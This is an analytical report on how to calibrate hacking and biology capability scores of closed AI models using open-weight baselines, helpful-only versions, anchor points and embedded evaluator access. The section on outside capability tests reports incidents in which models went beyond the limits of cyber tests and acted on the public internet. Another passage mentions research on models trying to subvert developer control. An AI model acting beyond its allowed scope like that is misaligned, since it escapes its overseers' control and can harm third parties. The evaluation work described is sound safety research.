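Government institutes mostly test closed models with system-level safeguards off, as UK AISI and CAISI did for the comparison with Kimi K3. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2's capabilities with those of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it also ran the closed models without these safeguards, but with their trained refusals still active. It then tested the safeguards on the public configurations of GPT-5.5 and three Opus models. The assessment therefore contains results from two versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and only the capability results are suitable for a calibration line.

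For hacking, this version may be nearly as good as a helpful-only one. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary o3 as their cyber baseline because it refused only 0.7% of the time. The CyberDualEval results are weaker support because filters caused almost all the refusals, and when a filter blocks a request first, testers can't see whether the model would have refused it. OpenAI has since trained Astra to resist jailbreaks more strongly, including in cybersecurity, so testers can't assume that o3's low refusal rate still applies and need to count refusals for each new model.

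In biology, refusals are too common to ignore, and Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3. Since it had no specialist training, the fairest comparison is with the version of gpt-oss they trained only to stop refusing.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports biology results from more than one version of the model. Refusals lowered scores on tests related to known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated tests related to novel weapons on the final Mythos 5.1. A summary elsewhere in the card incorrectly attributes all of these results to the final model.

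The name "Mythos" is also easy to misread. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in another. The second description is more accurate, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. So it is closer to a model with relaxed system-level safeguards than to a helpful-only version. Even the helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this made little difference to its conclusions.

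The choice of version can matter a lot in tests of influence campaigns. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 reports a capability result for the helpful-only version. The fully trained model continued to refuse, so its capability score would have measured little except refusals.

OpenAI ran many of the safety tests in the Astra card without system-level safeguards, but these tests measure how well the model refuses rather than its hacking ability. The version tested could matter for Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym, but not for its 100% on ExploitBench, since refusals can't have lowered a perfect score.

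Google's April 2026 safety framework and November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro both define thresholds by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures". A helpful-only version fits that definition best, but a tester might also claim to meet it by switching off the filters and leaving the refusals in place. The definition alone therefore doesn't show which line a Gemini score belongs with.

Specialist fine-tuning is the least common test condition. Anthropic's overview of its biology tests for Mythos 5.1 lists expert red teaming, trials with human participants and automated tasks, but no fine-tuning for biology. OpenAI gave specialist training to gpt-oss but not to o4-mini. For now, evaluators should compare closed models with the line fitted to scores from before specialist training, because they have no closed-model scores to check the line for scores after it.

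### Anchor points

Evaluators could correct the line using anchor points, which are closed models that outsiders with deep access have tested under the same conditions as the calibration set. Each anchor needs a helpful-only version, the same tools and number of attempts, and a score on the same general-capability index. The average distance between the anchors and the line is an estimate of the offset.

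Identical conditions include using the same version of the test software. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This reversed their order and moved the gap between them by 0.29 in log-odds. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant for its risk assessment, but an error of 0.29 is more than half the offset of 0.5 that evaluators might be looking for.

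A handful of anchors would be enough for a useful estimate. Suppose closed models scatter around their common offset with a standard deviation of 0.52 log-odds, equal to three index points on the invented line. With k anchors, the 95% margin of error on the offset is

1.96 × 0.52 / √k

This gives about 1.0 for one anchor, 0.6 for three and just under 0.5 for five. An evaluator would therefore need about five anchors to detect an offset of 0.5. Adding more would do little to improve a prediction for a new closed model, because most of the error comes from that model's own deviation. With five anchors, the interval is only about 10% wider than if the evaluator knew the offset exactly. The calculation leaves out error in the fitted line and assumes that the models deviate independently, which is doubtful for two models from the same developer.

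Helpful-only o3 is the closest thing to an anchor so far. Its index lies within the range of current open-weight models, and Wallace and colleagues ran some of its biology tests with SecureBio. But OpenAI prepared the model and ran the other tests itself. Older models like o3 would be good candidates for more anchors, because a developer risks less by sharing a helpful-only version of a model that newer ones have surpassed. But testing only older models wouldn't show whether the offset changes at the frontier, so the set would also need a few recent ones.

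### What the 2026 access arrangements could supply

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team.

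*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. None of those examples would obviously cover a score on a hacking test.

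METR's earlier work on Mythos 5.1 suggests what such a team could provide. Before the model's release, METR had ten business days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. That many scores should be enough to place the model on a general index, which would be useful because Anthropic's own index uses internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with Epoch's. But METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research, not its hacking or biology capabilities.

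With employee-like access, METR could find out which version of the model produced each published score, how often the model refused, how long staff spent on elicitation, and what security training the model had. These details would help separate the effects of elicitation and training on a prediction error. For a biology anchor, SecureBio is the more natural choice. It also works with Anthropic as an evaluator, and it has committed in its published principles to disclosing the model configuration and the access it had.

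OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow access to model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

Successive checkpoints from one training run could be especially useful for calibration. They differ in general capability but share a developer and much of their training data, so they could show how dangerous-capability scores rise with the index within a closed model family. Calibrating on open-weight models requires assuming that this slope is the same for closed models.

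However, the agreed work covers other questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing internal alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The narrow scope is the bigger obstacle to calibration, because even generous access produces no anchor if nobody has agreed to measure hacking or virology.

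Outside capability tests are a more likely source. In August 2026, OpenAI said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. If these testers publish refusal rates and run the same tests on open-weight models, the results could serve as an approximate anchor for hacking even without a helpful-only version.

Such tests also carry risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of outside cyber tests and acted on the public internet. The testers, who included UK AISI, were using configurations with reduced safeguards. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit who gets their least restricted models, though they can also use it as an excuse to withhold access.

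### Whether anchor points bring back dependence on developers

Anchor points reduce the independence from developers that makes calibration on open-weight models attractive. A developer decides whether to provide a model, prepares the helpful-only version and can end the arrangement. It also has an incentive to make the anchor model look weak, because a low anchor score lowers the corrected line and makes low scores from its later models look normal.

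The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. However, IT之家 reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

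These objections are serious, but they apply with more force to trusting every score that developers publish about their own models. A few anchors can support predictions for many later models, and using several limits how much one dishonest developer can distort those predictions. If an evaluator relied on a single anchor whose developer had lowered its score by 1.0 in log-odds, the prediction for the closed model at 158 would fall from 48% to 26%. If the evaluator also had four sound anchors, the prediction would fall only to 43%, and the bad anchor would stand out.

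This protection disappears if all five anchors come from the same company. Evaluators therefore need several developers to take part, and should agree with them on the models in advance so that companies can't offer only those with convenient results. This is feasible in principle, since four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models during one month in early 2026. Evaluators should also publish each prediction with and without the correction. Readers who distrust the anchors can then use the uncorrected prediction, though it assumes an offset of zero.

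### Bridging models

Some developers make both open-weight and closed models. A pair from one developer can help in comparing the two kinds, because the models are likely to share more of their training data and methods than models from rival companies do. If the closed model still lands above the line and the open-weight one doesn't, the developer's usual practices are a less likely explanation for the difference.

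Outsiders can also use the open-weight half to check how well the developer elicits its models, which they can't do with an anchor point unless they have special access. Suppose a developer uses the same setup to test both models and reports 20% for the open-weight one and 40% for the closed one. Outsiders then elicit the open-weight model and get 30%, so the developer's setup understated that model's score by 0.54 in log-odds. If it understated the closed model's score by the same amount, the closed model's true score is about 53%.

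The best published example is Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, which showed no sign of an offset in biology. Outsiders can repeat only the gpt-oss half of it. A similar comparison for hacking would be useful, as would one by Google of an open-weight Gemma model with a closed Gemini model of similar general capability.

Bridging pairs are less closely matched than they look, because developers have a reason to limit dangerous material more strictly in an open-weight model's training data, as OpenAI did with biology for gpt-oss. The two models could differ further if the open-weight model is distilled from its closed counterpart while the closed model's safeguards are running. A developer could account for both problems by disclosing what it filtered and distilled, but outsiders would again have to trust the disclosure.

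Anthropic has no open-weight family to pair with Claude, so its models can be calibrated only through anchor points or through offsets estimated from other companies' models. Claude's recurring strength in software engineering makes those offsets especially risky for exploit tests.
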